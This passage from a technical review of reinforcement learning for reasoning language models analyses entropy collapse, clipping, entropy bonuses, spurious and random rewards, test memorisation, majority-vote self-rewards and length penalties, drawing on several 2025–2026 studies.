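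For the Qwen models, the team also fitted the curve to the first 36 training steps and used it to predict accuracy over the next 200, with a typical error of about one percentage point. Three algorithms gave the same curve for a 7-billion-parameter model. But a close fit doesn't show that entropy and accuracy are causally linked, because in an ordinary run entropy falls, accuracy rises and both level off. Cui and colleagues also warn that the relation may not be universal, because other groups have seen different entropy patterns with other models and data.

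The relation did not hold in a later experiment. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the DAPO problems and held its entropy near the starting value with an adaptive entropy bonus. This bonus is an extra reward for spread-out probabilities that applies only when entropy is below a target and keeps growing while entropy stays there. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and overtook that of an ordinary run, whose entropy collapsed and whose accuracy levelled off early. The ceiling therefore applies only to runs in which entropy is allowed to fall.

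If the curve held on every test, the rank correlation between entropy and accuracy would be close to −1. Jin and colleagues trained a model only on mathematics and measured a correlation of −0.89 on a coding benchmark, but +0.42 on AIME 2024 and between −0.15 and +0.09 on four other mathematics benchmarks.

### What the clipping limits do

Raising the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 stopped entropy from collapsing in the DAPO team's runs. Tokens that reached the limit had an average probability below 0.2, so the limit mostly held back unlikely tokens. Jin and colleagues then varied the upper and lower limits separately.

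| Range of importance ratios | Entropy during training |
|---|---|
| 0.80 to 1.20 (default) | Collapsed |
| 0.80 to 1.28 | Rose |
| 0.72 to 1.20 | Collapsed most severely |
| 0.88 to 1.20 | Fell less than with the default |
| No limits | Fell less than in any run except 0.80 to 1.28 |

The upper clipping limit lowers entropy because it stops training from making rare tokens in correct answers much more common, which would spread the probabilities out. The lower limit raises entropy because it stops training from pushing rare tokens in wrong answers towards zero, which would concentrate the probabilities. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves this, and Hao, Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in training runs in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025).

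The effect of entropy loss on accuracy is less clear. The run without limits had the second-best average accuracy of the five runs, although its entropy fell. Increasing the number of updates per batch from one to four made entropy fall faster under the default limits and rise faster under the higher upper limit, but average accuracy on the mathematics tests improved by less than one point.

*DAPO* gives AIME 2024 scores after each successive change to the method.

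| Change, added to those above it | Score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 30 |
| Ignore responses cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38 |
| Penalise overlong responses gradually | 41 |
| Give every token equal weight | 42 |
| Keep only prompts with both correct and incorrect rollouts | 50 |

The higher clipping limit, which was meant to prevent entropy collapse, accounts for 2 of the 20 points, and filtering the prompts accounts for 8. The filter removes groups with zero advantage regardless of the model's entropy, so it directly addresses the harm that entropy collapse is supposed to cause. But the team added the changes in a fixed order, and the filter might have helped less without the higher clipping limit.

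### Entropy bonuses and the opposite failure

The traditional remedy is to add an entropy bonus, $\alpha H$, to the training objective, with $\alpha$ held constant. Cui and colleagues found this method very sensitive to the value of $\alpha$. Values of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect. At 0.005, entropy was stable but accuracy was no better than without the bonus, and at 0.01 entropy exploded. A KL penalty towards the starting model also kept entropy stable, but it lowered accuracy.

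In an entropy explosion, the model spreads its probability over so many tokens that its text may turn into gibberish or repetition. This can happen even without an entropy bonus. GRPO averages the loss within each response before averaging across responses, so a token in a 10,000-token response counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token response. The DAPO team found that long, rambling responses were therefore penalized too little, and entropy and response length rose together. Giving every token equal weight corrected this. In the team's later runs, a slow rise in entropy accompanied better performance.

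In one experiment, Hao and colleagues almost removed clipping by setting its limits to 0.01 and 6. Entropy then collapsed under plain GRPO and rose rapidly with an entropy bonus. Despite these opposite failures, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was similar, at 44.9% with plain GRPO and 46.0% with the bonus.

### Targeting particular tokens

More selective remedies act on the tokens that change entropy most. Cui and colleagues gave each token a score based on the covariance formula for entropy:

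$$c_t = \big(\log \pi_t - \overline{\log \pi}\big)\big(A_t - \bar A\big)$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the token's probability, $A_t$ is its advantage, and the bars mark averages over the batch. At the first step of one run, the average score was 0.003, while the top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65.

The tokens with these extreme scores must be mostly improbable ones in wrong answers, which training is about to make even less likely. Tokens that are already likely cannot score this high, although the usual explanation of entropy collapse is that training rewards them. In groups of 8, an advantage is at most about 2.65, so even if the average log-probability is −1, a token with probability 1 in a correct answer scores only about 2.65. A token with log-probability −6 in a wrong answer with an advantage of −1 scores 5.

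The team's first method, Clip-Cov, ignores a random 0.02% of tokens, chosen from those with scores between 1 and 5. The second, KL-Cov, penalises changes to the highest-scoring 0.2% of tokens in a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.02% in a 32-billion-parameter one. With KL-Cov, entropy stayed more than ten times as high as in the ordinary run. *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Bunch*, by Jang, Lee and Kim, also traces the collapse to premature confidence at a few decision points, and applies a KL penalty to about 5% of tokens.

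High-probability tokens in correct answers still matter because there are so many of them. Entropy collapsed quickly when Hao and colleagues trained only on correct rollouts, but stayed high when they trained only on incorrect ones. Jin and colleagues likewise identify tokens with positive advantages as the main cause of the collapse. They controlled entropy by adjusting the weight of these tokens, and accuracy remained competitive with other methods.

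Hao's team estimated the entropy change for each token from its probability, its advantage, the entropy at that position and whether clipping applies. These estimates had rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.72 with the measured changes, compared with 0.04 to 0.08 for the covariance estimate. The team's remedy, STEER, reduces by up to 30% the weight of tokens with large estimated changes in either direction.

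The next table gives average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks. The two teams used different benchmarks, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| Method | Cui, 7B | Cui, 32B | Hao, 7B | Hao, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 | 44.2 | 42.9 |
| Higher upper clipping limit | 38.8 | 47.2 | 44.7 | not tested |
| Entropy bonus | not in table | not in table | 44.5 | not tested |
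| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 | 45.7 | 41.2 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 | 44.4 | not tested |
| STEER | not tested | not tested | 48.6 | 45.2 |

Each team's method scored highest in that team's own comparison. KL-Cov beat GRPO by 6.4 points in Cui's largest experiment but by only 0.2 in Hao's, and Clip-Cov did worse than GRPO on Hao's 14-billion-parameter model. Hao's team also tested OPO, which changes the baseline and does not target entropy. On the 7-billion-parameter model, OPO scored 46.4, higher than every entropy remedy except STEER.

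Cui and colleagues observed no relationship between the entropy level their methods produced and the model's performance. The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run without Clip-Cov in which entropy stayed high while accuracy repeatedly rose and fell. In another run, with Clip-Cov, accuracy rose early, but the responses later became drastically shorter.

### Many wordings, one method

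Average token entropy can be a poor measure of how many ways a model can solve a problem. Suppose a model chooses among four methods with equal probability at the first token and then writes a fixed 1,000-token solution for the chosen method. The first token has an entropy of 1.39 nats and the rest have none, so the average is about 0.0014, which looks like a complete collapse. Another model might always use the same method but choose between two synonyms with equal probability at every position. Its average entropy would be 0.69.

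*All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) defines a strategy by how responses react to training. The inner product of the gradients of responses $i$ and $j$, written $K_{ij}$, determines how much an update on one affects the other. Two responses belong to the same strategy if $K_{ij}$ is positive and both have nearly the same inner products with all the other responses examined. To check whether these groups matched solution methods in the ordinary sense, the team had another language model sort correct answers to competition problems by method. Answers that used the same method reinforced each other far more than answers that used different ones.

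A simplified version shows how strategies compete. Let $\nu_\alpha$ be the probability of strategy $\alpha$ and $A_\alpha$ its advantage, and suppose that responses reinforce only others of the same strategy, all equally strongly. Then, up to a constant,

$$\frac{d\nu_\alpha}{dt} = \nu_\alpha\,(f_\alpha - \bar f), \qquad f_\alpha = \nu_\alpha A_\alpha$$

where $\bar f$ is the average of $f$ over the model's responses. This has the form of the replicator equation, which biologists use for populations that compete for a share of the total. A strategy grows if its $f_\alpha$ is above average, and among correct strategies the most common one has the highest $f_\alpha$. The earlier example follows this equation, with strategy B losing ground to the more common A although both are always correct.

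Huang and colleagues prove a stronger result for GRPO, DAPO and GSPO. If the learning rate is small enough and accuracy has not collapsed, the model very likely ends up putting almost all its probability on one strategy for each prompt. A second theorem gives the minimum number of usable strategies the model needs for a given accuracy. This minimum is of order $m N^{P-\gamma}$, where $N$ is the number of test questions, $P$ is the accuracy, $m$ is the smallest number of strategies the model had for any question before training, and $\gamma$ is a small correction for answers that fit more than one question. They argue that the two results conflict, so accuracy must eventually collapse.

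The minimum does not obviously rule out a model with one reliable method per question, since such a model has $N$ strategies, and $N$ exceeds $m N^{P-\gamma}$ for a large test set. The argument therefore also depends on the claim that going from $m$ strategies to one removes more entropy than a stable run can lose. On GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, strategies became concentrated without a collapse in accuracy, which contradicts any simple version of the rule. The team's explanation is that the theorem assumes a wide range of possible answers, and these questions have only four.

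Gradients for the full model are expensive to compare during training, so the team monitors a cheaper index. If $v_i$ is the gradient of response $i$'s log-probability with respect to the model's output scores, the index for a group of $G$ responses is

$$\text{MEI} = \frac{\lVert v_1 + \dots + v_G \rVert^2}{\lVert v_1 \rVert^2 + \dots + \lVert v_G \rVert^2}$$

The index equals 1 when the gradients are unrelated and $G$ when they are identical. The alarm threshold is 1.013, three standard deviations above the level in models before reinforcement learning. In a GRPO run, the index crossed this threshold early and then surged before accuracy collapsed, so the crossing warned of the collapse but did not predict when it would happen. Several runs with GRPO, DAPO, GSPO and GRPO with a KL penalty collapsed late in training. Prompts that asked for particular methods showed that the alternatives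 had become harder to elicit.

The remedy, *Mesh Learning*, starts with a stronger model that writes four short descriptions of possible methods for each training problem. The trained model samples separate rollouts for each description, and a penalty keeps the four methods growing at similar rates. Let $z_i$ be the average log-probability of the correct responses that use method $i$, and let $z_i^{\text{ref}}$ be the same average under the starting model. The penalty compares

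$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i - z_i^{\text{ref}}}}{\sum_k e^{z_k - z_k^{\text{ref}}}}$$

with 1/4. If one method's log-probability has grown by 1 more than the others', its $p_i$ is 0.475. The penalty then pushes its score down in proportion to 0.225 and pushes each of the others up in proportion to 0.075. If all four grow equally, the penalty does nothing.

A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 56.7% on AIME 2026 with Mesh Learning, compared with 43.3% with GRPO. GRPO with the method descriptions but without the penalty also scored 43.3%, so the descriptions alone do not explain the gain. The difference is only about four of the exam's 30 problems, but results for two other models and on other benchmarks also favor Mesh Learning. These results are better evidence for preserving methods than for preserving token entropy in general.

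### Entropy before reinforcement learning begins

A model's outputs may lose variety before reinforcement learning starts. Developers often fine-tune a model on worked solutions first, save several checkpoints, and pick the most accurate one for reinforcement learning. Aphale and Liu (2026) tested this practice on two coding models in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*. They fine-tuned each model for 1 to 5.8 passes over 5,000 problems, then ran GRPO for 400 steps from each checkpoint, with three seeds.

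For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, longer fine-tuning raised pass@1 but led to worse results after GRPO. The best pass@10 during the run was 0.806 for the least fine-tuned checkpoint and 0.481 for the most fine-tuned. Entropy before GRPO was as low as 0.12. For a 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, entropy never fell below 0.185, and the checkpoints kept the same order after GRPO. Aphale and Liu recommend rejecting checkpoints with an entropy below 0.18. They also suggest stopping a run if entropy falls by more than half between steps 10 and 150.

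The Qwen failures involved too few correct answers as well as too little entropy. By step 200, pass@1 had fallen to 2%. At that rate, about 85% of groups of 8 rollouts contain no correct answer. Adding an entropy bonus during GRPO did not bring the most fine-tuned checkpoint up to the level of the least fine-tuned one. Spreading out the probabilities again does not necessarily restore the correct solutions a model used to find.

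The evidence for entropy as a predictor is also limited. Across the 15 Qwen runs, the best pass@10 had a rank correlation of +0.69 with entropy and −0.75 with pass@1 before GRPO, so low initial accuracy predicted success at least as well as high entropy. Both depended on the length of fine-tuning, so their effects can't be separated in this experiment. The 0.18 threshold lies between the lowest entropies of the only two models tested.

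Shen (2026), in *Stage-1 Controls the Entropy Regime, Not the Outcome*, found that three ways of preparing a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model all led to 53–54% accuracy on geometry problems after reinforcement learning. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, which covers hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, confirms that high scores after fine-tuning can be misleading. It finds that prediction error on held-out reasoning examples and pass@k with many attempts are good predictors of performance after reinforcement learning. Pass@k measures more directly whether a model can still find correct answers.

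### Cause or by-product?

Much of the fall in entropy is a by-product of learning, as the covariance formula predicts for a model that is usually right. In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025), training rewarded the model only for low entropy, without an answer key, and its reasoning still improved. *What Broke & Why* describes low-entropy runs in which the model was still learning usefully, and recommends reading entropy together with validation accuracy.

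Data from Jin and colleagues are also evidence against a direct link between entropy and accuracy. Training on fewer problems lowered entropy, but a model trained on about 600 problems performed about as well as one trained on 17,000.

The adaptive bonus provides the best evidence that entropy loss can be a cause, because it kept entropy up and led to higher accuracy than an ordinary run from the same starting model. The mechanism is also clear, since identical rollouts have zero advantage. But the bonus affects every update, and the AIME result comes from one model. The mixed results of the other remedies suggest that preventing an entropy collapse often brings only a small gain.

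Loss of entropy can do harm even when accuracy does not fall. Jin's team found that GRPO made models more confident in both correct and wrong answers and narrowed the gap in confidence between the two. A negative entropy bonus, which speeds up the loss of entropy, made this worse, and a positive bonus reduced it. This is stronger causal evidence than the correlations between entropy and accuracy, because only the size and sign of the bonus changed.

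Low entropy is most likely to stall learning when a model still fails many problems but no longer produces different attempts at them. On problems the model already solves, losing variety reduces accuracy only slightly. However, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that continued training on such problems concentrates probability without expanding what the model can solve. Average entropy cannot distinguish these cases. Recording the share of groups with both correct and incorrect rollouts, separately for easy and hard problems, would show more directly whether the model still has something to learn from.

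## Experiments with random, wrong, self-made and exploitable rewards

Varied rollouts help only if the reward then favours the good ones. To measure how much of a gain comes from this selection, researchers can keep the training loop but replace the reward with one unrelated to correctness. The cleanest replacement is a coin toss. Like a placebo in a drug trial, it keeps the procedure the same, but the model's rewards do not depend on its answers.

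The covariance rule predicts that random rewards have no effect on average, because they have zero covariance with correctness and every other trait. Suppose 6 of 8 rollouts are correct and each of the 8 has a one-half chance of being rewarded, whether or not it is correct. Most rewarded answers will be correct, but so will most unrewarded ones. GRPO makes the first group more likely and the second less likely, so the effects on correctness cancel on average. Single runs can still drift up or down, because GRPO rescales the random rewards into advantages of the usual size, but this drift doesn't explain a gain that recurs across runs.

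### Gains from a coin toss

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) reported such a gain in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics, with several rewards. The table shows how much its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, changed from the initial 49.4% after 300 steps with each reward.

| Reward | What earns a reward of 1 | Gain in percentage points |
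|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | The true answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| One example | The true answer, with a single training problem | 26.0 |
| Wrong answers | A majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer inside the required box | 13.8 |

Changing the probability of a random reward made little difference to the final score. When each response had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a reward, a batch of 64 prompts with 16 rollouts each contained only about one group with nonzero advantages. Accuracy still rose by 15 to 20 points, though it fluctuated for longer first. Accuracy did not change when no response earned a reward.

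Training with correct rewards raised accuracy by only 7.7 points more than training with random rewards. That difference measures the contribution of correct answers only if both kinds of training improve the model in the same way, and it also depends on the test. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model's training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

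The effect also depended on the model. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with most of the rewards, including rewards for wrong answers. OLMo models improved substantially only with rewards for correct answers, and Llama models gained little or got worse with random rewards. A new training method tested only on Qwen may therefore look effective when almost any reward would have worked.

### Reasoning written as code

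Shao and colleagues first looked for a habit that training could have amplified. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers. It could not run the code, so it wrote out the expected output itself, in one case giving a square root correctly to 14 decimal places. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it.

Random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. If answers with and without code had each kept their original accuracy, this shift would have raised overall accuracy to about 59.5%, a gain of 10 points. That is roughly half the observed gain, so either switching to code helped more than these averages suggest or something else improved too.

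The team then changed the habit directly by making the model begin every answer by saying it would use Python, which raised accuracy by 15.0 points without any training. The same opening lowered the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by 21.6 points. In another experiment, the team gave no reward to answers containing Python. The format reward then stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the wrong-answer reward still produced its full gain on MATH-500, and correct rewards still worked. Code reasoning therefore explains the format result but not all the others.

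One OLMo model, by contrast, wrote code in 98% of its answers but did worse when it used code than when it didn't. Format and wrong-answer rewards normally harmed this model, but they improved its accuracy by 8.9 and 5.5 points respectively when answers with code earned no reward. An uninformative reward can therefore help or harm, depending on whether the habit it strengthens helps the model answer correctly.

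### A bias from clipping

Amplification still needs a cause, since a coin toss does not favour code. Shao and colleagues proposed clipping. Random rewards push a token's importance ratio $\rho$ up and down equally often, and the pushes cancel inside the clipping range. Outside it, clipping removes the pushes in one direction only, which leaves an average push of

$$\begin{cases}+\mu & \text{if } \rho<1-\varepsilon\\ 0 & \text{if } 1-\varepsilon\le\rho\le 1+\varepsilon\\ -\mu & \text{if } \rho>1+\varepsilon\end{cases}$$

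where $\mu$ is half the average size of an advantage. A rare token soon meets the downward push, but a very likely one can never reach the upper limit, so it only ever gets the upward push. Likely tokens should therefore become likelier, and the model's usual habits with them.

In these experiments, accuracy and code use rose with clipping and did not rise reliably without it. Two of the three ways of avoiding clipping also cut the number of updates to an eighth, which could explain the lack of change. The third removed clipping from the training code, and some of those runs reached high accuracy while others got worse.

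Chen, Li and colleagues (*Exploration vs Exploitation*, 2025) repeated the test on the same model with nearly the same settings and found almost the reverse. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. Entropy fell with clipping and rose without it, so falling entropy was not common to all the successful runs.

They also calculated that the ordinary part of the training objective is at least 17 times as large as the part that clipping changes. This is a weaker reason to doubt the clipping explanation than the conflicting experiments are, because the ordinary part averages zero under random rewards. Its accumulated noise grows with the square root of the number of updates, while a consistent bias from clipping would grow in proportion to the number of updates. A bias one seventeenth the size of the noise would therefore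 catch up after about $17^2 \approx 290$ updates.

Chen and colleagues suggest instead that strong models benefit because they produce fewer wrong answers for a coin toss to reward. In a group of $G$ rollouts with $n$ correct ones, they define the damage as the advantage that correct rollouts lose when random rewards replace true ones. On average it is

$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

This quantity shrinks as a strong model approaches perfect accuracy, which may explain why the curves of strong models fluctuate less. But it also equals the total advantage that true rewards would have given the correct rollouts, so the average push towards correct answers is zero however strong the model is. The formula therefore does not explain why accuracy should rise.

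The dispute continued into 2026. Shao and colleagues had originally left the exact mechanism open, but in the February revision of their paper they presented clipping bias as the explanation. Chen and colleagues cite contrary experiments by Oertell and colleagues, in which random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse.

### Answer format and the starting score

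A model can lose points for a correct answer by presenting it in the wrong way. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that the official chat template, the fixed text that marks the turns of a conversation, substantially lowered the scores of untrained Qwen models. Without the template, the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored about as well as the trained versions. Much of the apparent gain from training was therefore a recovery from a prompt that suited the model badly. Shao and colleagues also found that adding meaningless placeholder text to the prompt raised the untrained model's score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu list *Spurious Rewards* among several papers whose starting scores they dispute.

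Grading programs also differ in how they find an answer. If Qwen's own evaluation code cannot extract an answer from a multiple-choice response in the usual way, it searches the text for a letter, according to *Same Answer, New Box* (2026). A stricter program would mark the same response wrong.

The format reward, which rewards the model for putting its answer in a box, gave the smallest gain in the table. If the model only had to learn to box its answers, this reward might be expected to give the largest gain, so the result is some evidence that random rewards taught the model something else. The evidence is weak because the format reward's advantages drop to zero once every rollout contains a box, whereas random rewards keep producing updates.

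### Memorised test problems

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen's training data had included the test problems. To check, they gave models the first 60% of each problem's text and counted how often the models reproduced the rest word for word.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
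| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.0% on LiveMathBench, which was released after the model. The training results match this pattern. Random rewards raised accuracy by 21.4 points on MATH-500 and 10.2 on AIME 2024, but no uninformative reward raised it much on AIME 2025.

To create a test that no model could have memorised, the team generated random arithmetic expressions with 5 or 10 steps. Correct rewards steadily improved performance, and the trained Qwen model eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained one. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on the 5-step problems, and these gains faded on the 10-step ones. Rewarding wrong answers instead of right ones quickly destroyed performance.

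The comparison was not quite even, because the correct reward gave partial credit. If $a$ is the model's answer and $b$ the true one, the reward was

$$r = 1 - 0.5\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|},\,1\right)$$

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the true answer is 100, an answer of 100.2 earns about 0.90 and an answer of 110 earns 0.45. The team needed this because the answers had many decimal places and the model almost never got one exactly right. The experiment shows that random rewards do not reliably teach this kind of arithmetic. It is weaker evidence that memorisation caused the gains on MATH-500, since the new problems differ from competition problems in more than their novelty.

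Memorisation and clipping could also work together. Wu and colleagues point out that the tokens of a memorised solution tend to have high probabilities, and clipping bias would make such tokens even more likely.

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a Qwen model that Shao's team had trained with uninformative rewards, and traced its retrieval of memorised answers mainly to layers 18 to 20. They then restored the original weights in part of those layers and retested the model on MATH-500 questions that it had got wrong before training and right afterwards. Accuracy on these questions fell from 98% to 86%, while accuracy on LiveMathBench did not change.

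The choice of questions weakens this result. The team counted a question as leaked if training had turned a wrong answer into a right one. When a model already answers a set of questions almost perfectly, any disturbance can only lower its score. The untrained model also scored 78% on this set in the same experiment, so it could already answer many of the questions. A more selective intervention weakened the suspect neurons only when a detector found signs of memorisation. It removed 19 of 128 newly correct answers on MATH-500 and none on LiveMathBench or AIME 2025. This supports memorisation as part of the explanation, but most of the newly correct answers remained correct.

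Training with uninformative rewards slightly improved accuracy on LiveMathBench. Accuracy rose on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Yan and colleagues attribute this to better formatting and to abilities the model already had.

Other results are hard to explain by memorised answers alone. Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when researchers changed the numbers in familiar problems. In Chen's experiments, random rewards without clipping raised a Llama model's MATH-500 score from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before the gradients exploded around step 150. However, that model had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and Chen and colleagues report signs of contamination in both the model's original version and DeepSeek-R1. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that uninformative rewards helped a Llama model on two other kinds of task.

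### Random rewards as a probe

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used random rewards as a measuring tool. A random reward contains no information about which answers are right, so any improvement must come from what the model and the prompt already contain. The researchers applied the same random-reward training to saved copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model from different points in its development, and tested the copies on newly generated arithmetic word problems.

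| Stage of OLMo's earlier training | Starting accuracy | Average gain, correct rewards | Average gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining | Not stated | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Late pretraining | 2.5% | 79.5 | 4.3 |
| Start of mid-training | 13.5% | Large | 26.8 |

The gains at the start of mid-training cannot come from memorised answers, because the problems were new. The gains were also unreliable. Four of the eight runs, which ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, produced most of the average gain. Across 12 mid-training copies, the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points for only three copies.

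Another experiment tested Chen's idea that strong models benefit because they write better rollouts. The team trained two copies, one from late pretraining and one from early mid-training, on the same stored rollouts with the same random rewards. With one set of rollouts, the mid-training copy gained 4.5 points on average and the pretraining copy gained 0.6. With the other set, they gained 13.7 and 2.9. Better rollouts therefore cannot fully explain why strong models benefit.

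The team also replaced the training questions with random tokens. When the prompt kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When the prompt contained only random tokens, accuracy never exceeded 23%. A model cannot learn mathematics from a meaningless question, so in the successful runs it probably learned to respond better to the instruction. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the model may only have learned to produce its answers more reliably. Their test would then measure how easily training brings out an ability, but we would learn little from it about how deep the ability is.

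These results show that memorised answers can't fully explain the gains from random rewards, but memorisation may still have inflated Qwen's gains on older tests. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, treats the question as open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

### Training on a single example

In 2025 Yiping Wang and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning on a single mathematics problem. When Shao repeated the method, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 26.0 points on MATH-500, 3.1 fewer than it gained with the full training set. One problem cannot teach the algebra, geometry and number theory that the test covers, so most of this gain must come from better use of what the model already knew.

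The method's main limitation, which random rewards share, is that it worked on Qwen models but, with few exceptions, not on Llama or OLMo models. Shao's team used the same training problem for every model, although Wang's team had noted that different models may need different ones. The failures may therefore partly reflect a poor choice of problem.

Unlike a reward set by coin toss, a reward based on a single example provides information. If rollouts with careful arithmetic reach the right answer more often, the update strengthens careful arithmetic, and the habit carries over to other problems because they share the same weights. Once every rollout solves the example, the reward provides no further information. "Training on one example" covers several different procedures, and their results can differ. Wang's team found that an entropy bonus can improve results further. Shao's team left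 the bonus out, and their general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B reached 54.8% on MATH-500, compared with 71.2% for the version that Wang's team had released.

### Rewards from the model's own answers

Majority voting can supply a reward without an answer key. The model answers each question several times, and the responses that match the most common answer earn a reward. This works well at first because the most common answer is often right. But the reward measures agreement, so training increases agreement whether or not the majority is correct.

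A small calculation shows how accuracy can rise and then fall. Suppose the model's most common answer is right on 60% of problems, and the model gives it 80% of the time on those problems. On the other 40% of problems, the model gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time and the right answer 35% of the time. The natural policy gradient reinforces the most common answer on every problem, and we measure time so that the log-odds of that answer rise by 1 per unit.

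| Training time | Average agreement with the majority | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 62.0% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 63.3% |
| 2 | 91% | 62.0% |
| 4 | 99% | 60.4% |

Accuracy rises at first because the model becomes more consistent on problems it mostly gets right. Those gains soon run out, while on the other problems the model gives the right answer less and less often. As the reward approaches its maximum, accuracy approaches 60%, the share of problems on which the majority answer was right at the start.

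Accuracy can fall much further in real runs because problems share weights. A model can reach full agreement by giving the same simple answer to every question. If the training program takes a new vote at each step, the answer key changes along with the model. Shao's majority-vote runs avoided this because the team fixed the key before training. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* took votes from the current rollouts, and accuracy eventually fell at every setting.

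Rewarding a model for its own confidence creates the same feedback without a vote. A reasonably accurate model is right more often when it is confident, so accuracy can improve at first, as it did in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*. When the model is confidently wrong, the reward strengthens the mistake. This risk is greater with harder training problems because the model is confidently wrong on more of them.

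Cai and Sugiyama (2026), in *VI-CuRL*, emphasise noise instead. They argue that training without a reliable grader collapses because the gradient estimates vary too much, and they start with the prompts on which the model's entropy is lowest. If a share $\beta$ of the prompts remains, the variance of the gradient estimate is

$$\frac{V_{\text{rollouts}} + V_{\text{prompts}}}{\beta} + \frac{1-\beta}{\beta}\,\lVert\nabla \mathcal{L}\rVert^2$$

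The two $V$ terms are the variance from sampling rollouts and the variance between prompts, both within the selected set, and $\nabla\mathcal{L}$ is the average gradient on that set. Keeping half the prompts doubles the first fraction unless the selected prompts are less noisy, so the method helps only if confident prompts have less than half the usual variance.

Cai and Sugiyama report more stable training and better results than other methods. But noise alone would not make the reward rise while accuracy falls. Starting with confident prompts may also help because the model's majority answers are more often correct on those prompts, which would reduce the systematic error as well as the noise.

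### Length penalties and collapse

Developers often add a second goal to a correct reward, and the combination can fail even when the grader makes no mistakes. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* studies rewards for shorter reasoning. The researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model for 1,200 steps with groups of 16 rollouts. A correct answer of $\ell$ tokens earned $1+0.3(1-\ell/L)$, where $L$ is the length limit, so shorter correct answers earned more. Some runs also adjusted the reward for wrong answers by length, with weight $\beta$. Before training, the model scored 88.8% on MATH-500 and averaged 5,553 tokens per answer.

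| Run | Accuracy, step 400 | Accuracy, step 800 | Accuracy, step 1,200 | Tokens, step 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta=0$, first initialisation | 88.6% | 87.0% | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| $\beta=0$, second initialisation | 87.8% | 67.8% | 59.6% | 591 |
| $\beta=0.01$ | 87.8% | 65.4% | 65.8% | 901 |
| $\beta=0.05$ | 88.0% | 62.8% | 61.8% | 991 |
| $\beta=0.10$ | 86.8% | 82.8% | 66.2% | 1,453 |

All three runs with a length term for wrong answers collapsed, and so did one of the two without it. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* attributes the collapse of the three runs to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. When all 16 answers are wrong, an ordinary correctness reward produces no update. With a length term, the answers get slightly different rewards, and the division scales these differences up, so a few tokens more or less can matter as much as being right or wrong. The weight $\beta$ cancels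 out, so in such a group $\beta = 0.01$ has the same effect as $\beta = 0.10$. The paper describes the advantages as growing without limit, but in a group of 16 no advantage can exceed $\sqrt{15}\approx 3.87$.

The same thing happens when all 16 answers are correct, because their rewards then differ only in the bonus for short answers. All five runs had this pressure, including the one that collapsed with $\beta=0$.

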